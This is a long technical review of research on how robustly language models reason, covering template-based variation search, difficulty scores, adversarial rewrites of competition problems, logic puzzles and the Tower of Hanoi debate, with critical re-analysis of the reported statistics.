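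For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM-Symbolic, edit distance had an AUC of 0.78 when the references were the model's own correct responses. The AUC fell to 0.66–0.68 with correct responses from other models and to 0.70 with the templates' worked solutions. Mondorf and colleagues suspect that each model has its own ways of solving a problem. If so, the score partly measures whether a model is following its usual approach, and it is useful only as long as departures from that approach tend to go with failure.

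Other measures of reasoning have the same difficulty. Gull and colleagues count how many of the intermediate values in a worked solution also appear in a model's response, so a valid solution that bypasses one of those values loses credit. They conclude that the count measures how closely a model follows the expected route rather than how soundly it reasons. Xie and colleagues match a response's steps in order against a single worked solution. GPT-5 scored 67 out of 100 on their combined measure even though 82% of its final answers were correct. Part of the gap may come from sound solutions that use different steps. LPDS allows more variation because it has 200 references, all in the model's own style.

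The Mahalanobis score makes less use of that variety than edit distance does, because it treats the references as a single cloud. If a model has two methods, its references may form two clusters with the mean in the empty space between them. A response that muddles the two methods could then land near the mean and get a low score. Measuring the distance to the tenth-nearest reference would avoid this, but when the researchers tried it with Llama-3.1-8B on GSM-Symbolic, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.71, so separate clusters don't seem to have been a major problem.

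Reference responses can also be flawed, since a response qualifies if its final number is right. Gull and colleagues recalculated the arithmetic shown in correct answers and found apparent mistakes in 0.6% to 23% of them, depending on the model. If a model often makes an error that doesn't spoil its final answer, that error will look normal when compared with these references.

The opposite problem, a wrong response that looks normal, may grow as models improve. In EngTrace, most wrong answers from several weaker models lacked at least one expected intermediate value, compared with only 20% of those from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's other wrong answers contained all the right intermediate values, so their text may be very close to that of a correct solution. The LPDS results are mixed on this point. On GSM-Symbolic, the Mahalanobis score worked better for Llama-3.1-70B (AUC 0.87)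 than for the 8B model, but it worked worse for the 70B model on FinChain (0.67) and EngTrace (0.71).

### Two hundred points in 4,096 dimensions

The Mahalanobis formula requires the spread of the references in every direction, and 200 references are too few to estimate it. Two points can vary only along a line, three only within a plane, and 200 in at most 199 independent directions. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,897 independent directions. The covariance matrix therefore has no inverse, and the formula can't be used as written.

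Mondorf and colleagues do not explain how they inverted the matrix. One common remedy is the *pseudo-inverse*, which ignores the directions in which the references don't vary. Another is *regularization*, which adds a small constant to every variance. The two methods can give very different results. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the second variance is 0 instead of 1. With the pseudo-inverse, the point (0, 4) scores 0, as if it were a perfectly typical response. If the tester adds 0.01 to each variance, the same point scores 16/0.01 = 1,600.

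The choice therefore determines what happens when a response departs from the references in a way not seen among them, as a new kind of failure might. The high AUCs show that the researchers' method worked on their data, but another team that inverts the matrix differently could rank the same variations differently. The estimate is even poorer for templates on which a model gave fewer than 200 correct responses, because the researchers then used however many there were.

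Edit distance avoids the problem and loses little accuracy. It is also the only one of the two scores that outsiders can compute for closed models, whose providers return text but not hidden states. The LPDS experiments don't show how well it would work on closed models, since all seven models tested were open and none was a reasoning model. Gull and colleagues graded only the answer text, but some providers return a model's reasoning separately, so an answer could look normal even if the reasoning behind it had gone badly wrong. Models that don't allow greedy decoding add another complication, because two correct responses to the same question will differ by chance.

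### Predicting robustness from the question

A score computed from the question alone would take less compute and would actually predict difficulty. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition on a related task, in which entrants use a model's internal workings to predict whether a model that solves an olympiad problem will still answer correctly after the problem is changed. On a small sample, the organizers' two baseline methods were right 58% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

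One entry uses the expected length of the response. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, had a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-4B, answer 497 olympiad problems twice each, and recorded the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote. They then fitted *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of hidden-state values, to estimate this length while a model is only reading the question. For a problem p, the estimate is

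D(p) = average over layers ℓ of [ w_ℓ · h_ℓ(p) + b_ℓ ],

where h_ℓ(p) is the average hidden state over the question at layer ℓ, rescaled to a standard range, and w_ℓ and b_ℓ are the fitted weights and constant. If D(p) is below a threshold, the method predicts that the model's answer is robust. Fitting the weights requires no information about robustness. To set the thresholds, the researchers submitted constant predictions to the competition and worked out from the scores how many of the hidden cases were robust.

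The probe got 28 of 34 labeled cases right, compared with 24 for a method based on question length and 18 for always making the same prediction for a given model. The probe's AUC was 0.88 (95% interval 0.71 to 1.00). However, the researchers had already looked at these cases when they decided that shorter expected responses should count as robust. A simpler method that used only the words in the question reached an AUC of 0.87, so this small sample can't show that hidden states are needed. On the competition's hidden cases, the probe got 10 of 14 right, one more than the constant predictions.

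The relationship also reversed on 137 labeled cases from MATH, where the AUC was 0.35, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.45, so problems with *longer* expected responses tended to be the robust ones. Ishraq and colleagues attribute this to how the labels work. An answer counts as fragile if accuracy drops by at least 25 percentage points under any one type of change. On the olympiad problems, the decisive change was most often an added premise that contradicted the rest, though this estimate rests on only seven problems. The right response is then to report that there is no solution, so this change tests whether the model checks its premises. On MATH, the decisive change was usually a move to a different domain, and the data included that change for 88% of the easiest problems but only 45% of the hardest.

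It is also unclear whether the models use the quantity that the probe measures. When the researchers shifted Qwen3.5-4B's hidden states in the direction that the probe associates with longer responses, the probe's estimate rose but the responses did not get longer. They tried this at only one layer and one strength, so a different intervention might still have an effect.

The probe's success on olympiad problems is compatible with the near-chance results for questions in LPDS. When two of the four small models had labels for the same olympiad problem, the labels agreed in all 20 pairs. The probe therefore only had to separate fragile problems from robust ones, which can differ in topic, wording and length. LPDS compares variations of a single problem, which differ in little besides names and numbers. Ishraq and colleagues did not test their probe on that harder task, although the expected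 length of a response might well rise when the numbers become more awkward.

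## Searching for the variations a model fails

A tester who can score variations can also search for the highest-scoring ones. Scoring every variation usually takes too much computation, because the model has to answer each one first. Mondorf and colleagues use *beam search*, which keeps a short list of the best candidates found so far, called the beam, and makes small changes to each of them. In LPDS, the best candidates are the variations with the highest Mahalanobis scores, meaning that the model's responses to them are furthest from its usual correct ones.

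The search starts from a base problem or a random variation and repeats five steps 15 times:

1. For each variation in the beam, replace one slot at a time with every other allowed value, and discard any result that breaks the template's constraints. Add some random variations from the template, about a fifth as many as the replacements.
2. Give every candidate a cheap score based only on the question.
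3. For each variation in the beam, keep 16 candidates: about ten with the highest cheap scores and about six chosen at random from the rest.
4. Have the model answer the candidates that remain, and compute the Mahalanobis score of each response.
5. Keep the 16 highest-scoring variations, old or new, as the next beam.

The low-compute score uses *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the network processes it. The score is the distance between the average embedding of the question's tokens and the same average for questions the model has answered correctly.

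During the search, the researchers also update the reference set with each batch of 50 new correct answers. A correct but unusual solution therefore counts as less unusual as the search goes on, and the beam is less likely to keep similar ones.

### One round on the shrimp problem

Suppose the search starts from the 90-shrimp problem, where the cook peels 6 a minute and sautés batches of 30 in 10 minutes each. With twenty names and ten foods to choose from, it has 52 valid neighbors:

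| Slot | Valid replacements | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cook's name | any other name | 19 |
| Food | any other food | 9 |
| Peeled per minute | 5, 9, 10, 15 | 4 |
| Batch size | 45 | 1 |
| Minutes per batch | 5 to 20, except 10 | 15 |
| Total | 60, 120, 150, 180 | 4 |

The search also adds about ten random variations. The low-compute score and the random picks narrow these 62 candidates to 16, which the model answers. Suppose one of them changes the time per batch to 17 minutes, and the model miscalculates 3 × 17 as 41 and answers 56 minutes instead of 66. The response contains two wrong numbers, so the variation will probably score high and stay in the beam.

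Reaching the 180-shrimp problem takes at least four rounds, because it differs in four numbers. The total has to change before the cook's rate can become 12 shrimp a minute, since 12 doesn't divide 90. The random variations in the first step help the search get past such barriers.

The first round starts with one variation and produces 16 answers. Each later round can produce 256, so the whole search needs up to 3,600. That is less than 1% of the 419,200 shrimp problems, but those problems contain only 2,096 different combinations of numbers. A tester could try every combination with one name and one food, using fewer answers than the full search. The search makes more sense for larger templates, such as those in engineering.

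### What drives the search

The low-compute score contributes little, since its AUC for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM-Symbolic is only 0.54. If the model would fail 10% of the candidates and the scores follow normal distributions, it would fail about 12% of the ten or so that the filter selects.

Most of the search's success must therefore come from the steps after the model has answered. The Mahalanobis score ranks failures near the top, the beam keeps them, and the next round tries their neighbors. This helps only if the neighbors of a failed variation are more likely to fail, and tests suggest they are. When the researchers tripled the number of random variations added in the first step, Qwen-2.5-32B's error rate on the variations it answered fell from 14.5% to 10.6%. The other three models tested also made fewer errors. The researchers report no run without the low-compute filter, which would have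 shown how much it adds.

Neighbors can also fail together because they require the same calculation. In the shrimp example, 32 of the 52 neighbors of the failed variation still require 3 × 17, and most of those 32 change only the name or the food. If the model makes the same mistake each time, the search will count one weakness dozens of times. The failures would all be real, but the error rate would make the model seem to have more weaknesses than it does.

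### The drops compared with random sampling

Mondorf and colleagues found that the search quickly filled its beam with failures. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM-Symbolic, the median accuracy on the variations in the beam was 0% after six rounds. This could happen even if the search never found an area of the template where failures were more common. By then the model had answered up to 1,296 questions. If it failed 10% of them, there would be about 130 failures for 16 places in the beam, and any score that separates failures from correct answers well would fill the beam with failures.

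A better test compares the model's accuracy on all the problems it answered during the search with its accuracy on an equal number of random variations. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy dropped by 17.6% relative to the base problems during the search, compared with 9.7% under random sampling. Qwen-2.5-72B's dropped by 9.0%, compared with 2.2%. The 32B version of Qwen lost 11.9% during the search, but Llama-3.1-70B lost only 2.3%.

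According to the paper's abstract, drops are "up to 5× larger" under the search than under random sampling. The text gives both drops for only two models, Llama-3.2-3B with a ratio of 1.8 and Qwen-2.5-72B with a ratio of 4.1, so the abstract's figure comes from another model, which the text doesn't name. The ratio is also misleading, because it depends heavily on how small the random drop is. The search added 7.9 points to Llama's drop and 6.8 to Qwen's, even though Llama's ratio is smaller.

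The finance and engineering templates have no original benchmark to compare with, so the researchers report error rates. On FinChain, Qwen-2.5-72B got 20.1% of the variations found by the search wrong, compared with 11.9% of the random ones. EngTrace was harder, and Llama-3.2-3B failed 74.3% of the variations found by the search. On both collections, every model had a higher error rate on these variations than on random ones.

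The size of these differences depends on the search settings as well as the model, as the runs with more random variations showed. Drops found by LPDS are therefore comparable only when the searches used the same settings.

### Robustness curves

The researchers also measured how accuracy changes as problems get harder. For each template, they sorted the variations from the search by difficulty score and divided them into 20 groups of equal size. They then averaged each group's accuracy over all templates. The result is a robustness curve that runs from the easiest group to the hardest.

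On GSM-Symbolic, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy stayed fairly stable up to group 14, then fell to 18% in the hardest group. Llama-3.1-8B was below 80% at group 10 and ended at 11%. Llama-3.1-70B stayed above 80% up to group 16 and ended at 42%.

Mondorf and colleagues summarize each curve by the area under it, rescaled so that 1 means perfect accuracy in every group and 0 means no correct answers. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.82, Llama-3.1-8B 0.71 and Llama-3.1-70B 0.90. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, almost matched the 70B model at 0.89.

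This number contains almost no information about difficulty. Because the groups are the same size, the average height of the curve is simply the average accuracy on all the variations from the search. The published error rates confirm this:

| Model and templates | Accuracy on all searched variations | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM-Symbolic | 55.8% | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Symbolic | 71.6% | 0.71 |
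| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM-Symbolic | 81.0% | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, GSM-Symbolic | 85.6% | 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, FinChain | 79.9% | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, EngTrace | 25.7% | 0.24 |

A model whose performance declines slowly and one whose performance holds steady and then collapses could have the same area under the curve, so finding where a model starts to fail requires looking at the curve itself.

### Why the curves slope downward

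The curves would slope downward even if no variation were harder than any other. If a model got 20% of problems wrong regardless of the names and numbers, its wrong responses would still get higher scores, because the score partly reflects the mistakes themselves. Sorting by score would move those responses into the last few groups, where accuracy would be close to zero. A steep curve therefore mainly confirms that the score detects failures.

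The overall difference between searched and random variations is harder to explain by slips unrelated to the problem. If the imaginary model's slips were of that kind, the neighbors of a failed variation would fail no more often than any others, and the search would find failures no more often than random sampling. The search found them more often for all seven models, so their failures must depend partly on what fills the slots, although repeated copies of the same failure may account for some of the difference.

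Comparing curves between models is more difficult. Each model has its own difficulty scores and search, so the hardest group for Llama-3.1-8B contains different problems from the hardest group for Qwen-2.5-7B. A search guided by a less accurate score will also find fewer failures, which makes the model look more robust. Llama-3.1-70B's score had an AUC of 0.87 on GSM-Symbolic, so this doesn't explain why the model did so well there. But on FinChain its AUC was only 0.67, so its area of 0.78 there may overstate its robustness.

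A fairer comparison would pool the variations found for all the models and test every model on the whole set. Testers can also use a scale of difficulty that doesn't depend on any model. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) does this with tasks such as counting and travel planning, where raising a setting such as document length increases the computation needed. Every model faces the same problems at each setting, but a drop in accuracy at higher settings may reflect the extra computation.

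### Larger numbers again

LPDS may also increase the workload. The search can pick large numbers more often than random sampling does, but not larger ones, because the researchers kept the number ranges of GSM-Symbolic. In the shrimp template, the digit-load measure γ runs from 4.4 to 6.4, so the product of the four numbers can vary by a factor of about 100.

The re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. For Phi-3.5-mini, each extra unit of γ multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.74. At that rate, a model with 90% accuracy would fall to 87% if the search raised γ by one. This three-point drop could account for a noticeable part of the seven or eight points that the search adds, but it can't explain an accuracy of 11% in the hardest group. Mondorf and colleagues don't compare the size of the numbers in searched and random variations, though that would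 be easy to check.

Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, tried to exclude large numbers from the start. Their software works out the calculation behind a word problem, replaces its numbers with other small ones, and computes the new answer. Altering GSM8K problems this way lowered accuracy by 12 to 26 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 (70B), Gemma4 (31B) and GPT-OSS (120B). On MAWPS and MultiArith, two collections of shorter and more regular problems, most scores stayed near or above 98%.

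These results suggest that even small new numbers cause many failures, but the drops are surprisingly large for models of this strength and may partly have other causes. The researchers altered only problems that the source model had originally solved, so its accuracy started at 100% and any ordinary unreliability would count as a drop. The automatic rewriting may also have produced some faulty problems. Longer problems give it more chances to go wrong, which would explain the difference between GSM8K and the simpler collections just as well as weak reasoning does. But the researchers checked each stage and audited the results, so faulty problems probably don't fully explain the drops.

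### Newer models and a faulty answer key

Nobody seems to have published an LPDS search on reasoning models, or on anything newer than the seven models from 2024. A search on grade-school arithmetic would probably find few failures now, since newer models did well in the rerun of GSM-Symbolic.

Templates for harder problems might yield more variations that models fail. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues are writing symbolic templates for 180 olympiad-level problems for the AIMO Interpretability Challenge. They report that variations made from the first templates can systematically mislead GPT 5.2, Gemini-Pro and Qwen. These variations come in sets with a particular kind of change and were not found by searching for each model's failures.

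Their published example shows how difficult it is to write a correct template at this level. The problem gives the three sides of a triangle and asks for the length of a certain segment as a fraction m/n in lowest terms, with m + n as the answer. The solution program computes the length as a decimal and looks for the closest fraction with a denominator below 1,000. The template's stated constraints allow BC = 101, CA = 120 and AB = 40. Working through the program's own formulas exactly gives

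6,212,409 / 448,709,

which is already in lowest terms. The program would never try that denominator, so it would return a different fraction, and a model that solved the problem perfectly would get it wrong according to the answer key. The organizers may filter out such cases before using them.

Errors like this do more harm in a search than in random sampling. A search that looked directly for wrong answers would keep returning to the part of the template with the faulty key, because every model would seem to fail there. LPDS is partly protected because it looks for unusual responses, and a normal correct solution won't score high just because the key is wrong. But that solution would still count as an error in the final results.

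### Making questions harder for every model

A search can also aim for questions that are hard for models in general. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, trained a language model to rewrite competition problems so that other models would fail them. They measured difficulty with item response theory, which also estimates the ability of each test-taker. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that a test-taker with ability θ solves a question with difficulty d is

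P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d)).

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. The researchers had 35 language models answer 2,000 math questions. From the answers, they estimated an ability of 2.81 for QwQ-32B and −0.14 for GPT-4o. On a question with a difficulty of 0.78, the formula gives QwQ-32B an 88% chance of answering correctly and GPT-4o a 29% chance.

Li and colleagues prefer this measure to a plain error rate because it is supposed to account for which models solved a question. They point to two questions, each solved by 13 of the 35 models (37.14%), with difficulties of 0.60 and 0.78, and say that stronger models solved the first. But in the Rasch model, a question's estimated difficulty depends only on *how many* test-takers solved it. The difference probably comes from the 400 simulated students they added to the data, or from approximations in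 the fitting.

A new question has no answers yet, so the researchers trained a second system to compare two questions by their text and estimate which is harder. It reached an AUC of about 0.72. They then trained the rewriter, based on Qwen3-8B, by *reinforcement learning*, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. For a question q and its rewrite q′, the main part of the reward was

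R = ½ [p(q′, q) − p(q, q′)] + ½ C,

where p(q′, q) is the estimated probability that the rewrite is harder than the original, p(q, q′) is the estimate for the reverse, and C is 1 if GPT-5-mini judges the rewrite correct and −1 if not. Suppose the estimates are 0.8 and 0.2. A correct rewrite earns 0.8, and an incorrect one earns −0.2.

Even with the second term, GPT-5 judged only 42.5% of the trained rewriter's output to be correct. The researchers therefore used GPT-5 to filter the rewrites of two American competitions, AIME-24 and AMC-23, and then had people check the answers. Every model took the same final tests, so their scores are easier to compare than the curves in LPDS, although GPT-5 may have benefited from helping choose the questions.

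| Model | AIME-24 (30 questions) | AMC-23 (40 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 → 26 | 40 → 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 → 27 | 40 → 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (thinking) | 28 → 25 | 40 → 40 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 16 → 11 | 35 → 33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9 → 1 | 23 → 18 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3 → 1 | 22 → 20 |

The abstract reports an average drop of 21.73% across 26 models. The drop is relative to each model's original score, so losing two AIME questions counts as a 67% drop for GPT-3.5-turbo but a 7% drop for GPT-5. The results table lists only 23 models. Their average relative drop is 24.4%, but their average absolute drop is only about nine percentage points.

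### Whether the rewrites keep the logic

Many of the rewrites clearly change the original problem's logic. The rewriter's instructions allow it to add calculations, hidden conditions and more advanced concepts. When Li and colleagues sorted the results, the largest group, 44.3%, combined surface changes with deeper ones, such as extra steps or a different quantity to find.

In one example, a person picks 10 marbles at a time from a bag of 100, "with replacement", and the question is how many times they must do this to have a 95% chance of having seen every marble. The answer is 76, which is correct if each marble goes back before the next pick. The rewrite is on the same topic, but the person now draws ten different marbles before returning them, the required chance is 99%, and the solver has to use two specified approximations. The new answer is 93.

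The researchers also tested rewrites that they judged to have changed only the surface of the question. One uses letters for the numbers of left-handed and right-handed players in a table-tennis tournament, and the answer is still 36. Accuracy still fell from 80% to 69% on easy questions, 69% to 56% on medium ones and 63% to 44% on hard ones. These results are better evidence of fragile reasoning than the headline drop.

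The results are not conclusive. The percentages are consistent with a set of 22 questions answered by ten models, and a few awkward rewrites could have a large effect on so small a set. The researchers report a p-value of about 2 in 100 billion, but their test appears to treat every answer as independent evidence, although models often fail the same questions. Their definition of a surface change also includes new numbers and distracting information, both of which can make a problem harder or change its answer.

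### Worst cases and averages

Random sampling and searching measure different things. Let q(v) be the share of real use that involves variation v, and e(v) the probability that the model fails it. The average failure rate is

Σ q(v) × e(v),

summed over all variations, while the worst case is the largest e(v). Random sampling estimates the average if the tester draws variations as often as users would. A search looks for the worst case. With greedy decoding, e(v) is either 0 or 1, so the worst case is total failure as soon as the search has found one variation the model gets wrong. What matters then is how common such variations are and what they have in common.

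The drops reported for LPDS are averages over the variations that one particular search visited. A 17.6% drop therefore doesn't mean that users would see 17.6% more errors, and it doesn't set a limit on how badly the model can do.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a search can mislead in two ways. It may find failures too rare to occur in practice. If the model fails only one of the 419,200 shrimp problems and all are equally likely, a user would see that failure about once in 419,200 uses. A search may also miss real failures because it stops too early or tries the wrong variations. LPDS would tend to miss wrong responses that closely resemble correct ones.

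That paper proposes a way to estimate rare failures without searching for them. The tester takes a sample of realistic queries and measures how likely each is to produce the unwanted behavior. The tester then fits an extreme-value distribution, which describes the largest values in a sample, to forecast how likely the worst queries in a much larger set are to produce it. The method works only if the sample resembles real use, so the researchers suggest taking queries from past usage or a small beta test.

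A tester could use search to find a possible weakness and random sampling to measure how much it matters. Suppose a search on the shrimp template kept returning failures with batches of 45. The tester could then randomly sample problems with that batch size to measure the failure rate, and check past queries to see how often users ask about similar quantities.

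## What explains the failures

Finding a variation that a model fails doesn't show why it failed. Suppose a model solves the 90-shrimp problem, but when each batch takes 17 minutes instead of 10, it answers 56 minutes instead of the correct 66. It may have memorized the original, or it may find 3 × 17 harder than 3 × 10. It may know how to multiply but have made a mistake this time. Or its method may depend on irrelevant details, such as which food is in the pan.

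| Explanation | Prediction | Test on the shrimp problem |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: the model reproduces familiar text | Originals beat new variations that are equally hard | Use new numbers that are no harder than the old ones |
| Harder computation: the variation demands more work | Errors follow the size of the numbers or the length of the solution | Keep the steps but make the numbers smaller |
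| Slips: the model knows the method but carries it out unreliably | Errors build up with the number of steps and shrink with checking | Ask again, or ask for a check |
| Content: the procedure itself depends on the subject matter | Neutral changes of wording alter the result at equal workload | Change only the food |

Several of these explanations can apply to the same failure. For instance, harder arithmetic makes slips more likely. Different models can also fail for different reasons, as the re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic suggested.

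### Recalled answers and familiar methods

Memorized answers probably explain only a small share of failures. In RV-Bench, three strong models showed the pattern expected of a memorized answer on only about 6% of competition problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reports another sign of contamination. People scored higher on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, but models scored lower, perhaps because their training data included the older exam. This is weak evidence because the AIME has only 30 questions a year.

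Changing the numbers in a problem stops a model from recalling the answer, but it can still recall the method. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes contamination with test questions from contamination with the type of task. A model that has seen three school math problems may have to reason its way through the fourth, but after 10,000 it may solve the next one by habit, even if the question is new. Testing with variations of a template doesn't distinguish these cases, because all the variations use the same familiar steps.

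When the numbers in a problem got larger, calculation mistakes became the main cause of failure for the models that Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga tested. It is still unclear whether models make mistakes when applying methods they know, and whether a problem's content affects their performance when the workload is the same.

### Logic puzzles of growing size

Puzzles that grow under fixed rules are a good test for slips, because the solution gets longer while the method stays the same. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 logic grid puzzles for *ZebraLogic*, each with two to six houses in a row and two to six attributes, such as the occupant's name, drink and hobby. In one puzzle with three houses, Eric drinks milk, doesn't live in the second house, and lives directly to the right of the person who loves cooking. Eric therefore can't live in the first house either, so he lives in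 the third and the cook lives in the second. Three more clues settle the rest.

To create a puzzle, a program fills in the grid at random, lists every type of clue that is true of it, and then removes clues while checking that only one solution remains. With N houses and M attributes, there are

(N!)^M

ways to fill the grid. That is 216 for the puzzle with Eric and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for six houses with six attributes. A model gets credit only if every cell is right.

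| Model | Under 10³ possibilities | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |

The two top-scoring models, both reasoning models, held up much better than the others. Increasing Llama's size from 8 to 405 billion parameters helped on small puzzles but hardly at all on large ones. The researchers also measured difficulty by counting how often the solver Z3 hit a contradiction and had to backtrack. On puzzles with fewer than 20 such conflicts, o1-preview wrote about 400 reasoning tokens per conflict. Beyond 30 conflicts, its reasoning stopped getting longer.

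GPT-4o's failures were only partly random. Trying again helped, as it solved 31.7% of the puzzles with one attempt each and 69.1% at least once in 128 attempts. In the group with 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ possibilities, it solved 2.5% at the first attempt. If every puzzle in that group had a 2.5% chance of success each time, 128 attempts would solve 96% of them. But GPT-4o solved only 49%, so it must have had almost no chance on many of those puzzles.

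Asking GPT-4o to check its answers hardly helped. When Lin and colleagues told it to look for mistakes, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 33.0%, then fell to 32.1% after a second request. This is evidence against the explanation that the failures are slips only if GPT-4o can check its work reliably, and it may not be able to.

Large grid puzzles can require a great deal of search even for a computer, so failures on them can reflect both slips and harder computation. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses Tents, a puzzle that requires less search. The player places a tent beside each tree in a grid, keeps the tents apart, and matches the totals given for the rows and columns. A known algorithm solves it in time proportional to the size of the grid. Even so, none of the four reasoning models tested solved a grid with more than 100 cells. OpenAI's o3-mini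 wrote more as the grids grew to about 100 cells and less after that, but the other models showed no such decline.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee and colleagues became the center of the argument in June 2025. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a line have to swap sides. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. The researchers collected 25 responses per puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator.

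On the smallest puzzles, models without extended reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds solved almost none of the large ones. As puzzles approached the size at which a reasoning model failed, it began to write less, although it had plenty of its 64,000-token limit left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

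Occasional slips can make a model's success rate collapse to near zero even if it has a correct method. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it completes n moves without an error with probability pⁿ. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the success rate. A model that solves 90% of five-disk puzzles would solve 81% with six disks, 66% with seven, 43% with eight, 19% with nine and 3% with ten.

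Models seem to make more errors per move on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles. According to *The Illusion of Thinking*, the first error in an eight-disk solution typically came around move 40, which suggests that about 97.5% of moves were right. If that rate were constant, a model would solve only 46% of five-disk puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. It also made its first error before move 50 with twelve disks, but after move 100 with ten. Moves may be less reliable on larger puzzles because the model has more disks to keep track of or because it puts less work into each move.

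Solution length doesn't explain the differences between puzzles either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but usually only about four in River Crossing, where the puzzle with three pairs takes 11 moves to solve. The researchers suspect that River Crossing solutions are rarer on the web, which would make familiarity part of the explanation.

Researchers also gave the models the algorithms for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Performance still collapsed at about the same point as without them, so finding the method was probably not the obstacle. The models seem to have failed to carry out the instructions, which is roughly how the researchers interpret the result.

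### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) replied to *The Illusion of Thinking* within days, arguing in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that practical limits had been mistaken for failures of reasoning. The strongest objection is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the original study included such puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. The later version of *The Illusion of Thinking* leaves them out and points to failures on puzzles with only three pairs, which are solvable.

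The objection about output length is weaker. A move takes about ten tokens, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for about 12 disks. Most models collapsed before nine, and an eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit. Lawsen acknowledges this and argues that the models chose to stop early, citing one that said it was stopping to keep its answer from getting too long. That could explain incomplete solutions, but not illegal moves near the beginning.

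Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials. The programs show that the models have access to the method, but not that they can follow it for 32,767 moves. The models may also simply have recalled the code, since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise. Lawsen further notes that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, while the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest can be much harder, so a model that tried to find it would have had more work to do.

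*The Illusion of Thinking* also answers the objection that random token choice causes the collapse. At temperature 0, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks. With sampling, it still succeeded 18.2% of the time at that size and collapsed at nine. So random choice didn't cause the failures and even helped a little. But a slip needn't be random, since at temperature 0 a model that gets a disk's position wrong will make the same mistake every time.

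### Newer results on the same puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time to avoid long answers. Each request started from the position the model had reached. It still had trouble at around eight disks, so output limits can't be the full explanation. But the model still had to get every move right, so errors could accumulate. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

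Gemini solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs and a boat for three. With room for four, one pair can ferry all the others across, one pair at a time, so the solver repeats a short routine. A boat for three leaves far fewer ways to avoid a forbidden combination. Difficulty therefore depended much more on how tightly the rules restrict the next move than on the length of the solution. Gemini also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the 11-move version that most of the models in the original study had failed to solve.

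*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of an error that a model did not correct. Qwen3-4B, a small model answering without extended reasoning, played a seven-disk puzzle correctly until it broke the rules at move 23. It continued with invalid moves and at move 63 output the claim that all the disks had arrived, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves.

*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) combines these effects in a model of compounding errors. In this model, how well a sequence model can learn a puzzle depends on how fast the solution grows, how many moves are possible at each step, and how local the effect of each move is. That would explain why the number of moves alone predicts performance so poorly. The puzzle sizes at which models collapsed in 2025 are probably out of date, because much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested then.

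### Putting mistakes into a model's reasoning

A model that makes a mistake can still reach the right answer if it corrects the mistake. To test this, researchers insert a mistake into a half-finished solution and let the model continue. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then changed something in it, such as a decimal point or an operation. In one GSM8K problem, a worker earns 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime. With this changed to 1.5 in the solution, Llama 3.3 first calculated with 1.5, then corrected it to the 1.2 given in the problem.

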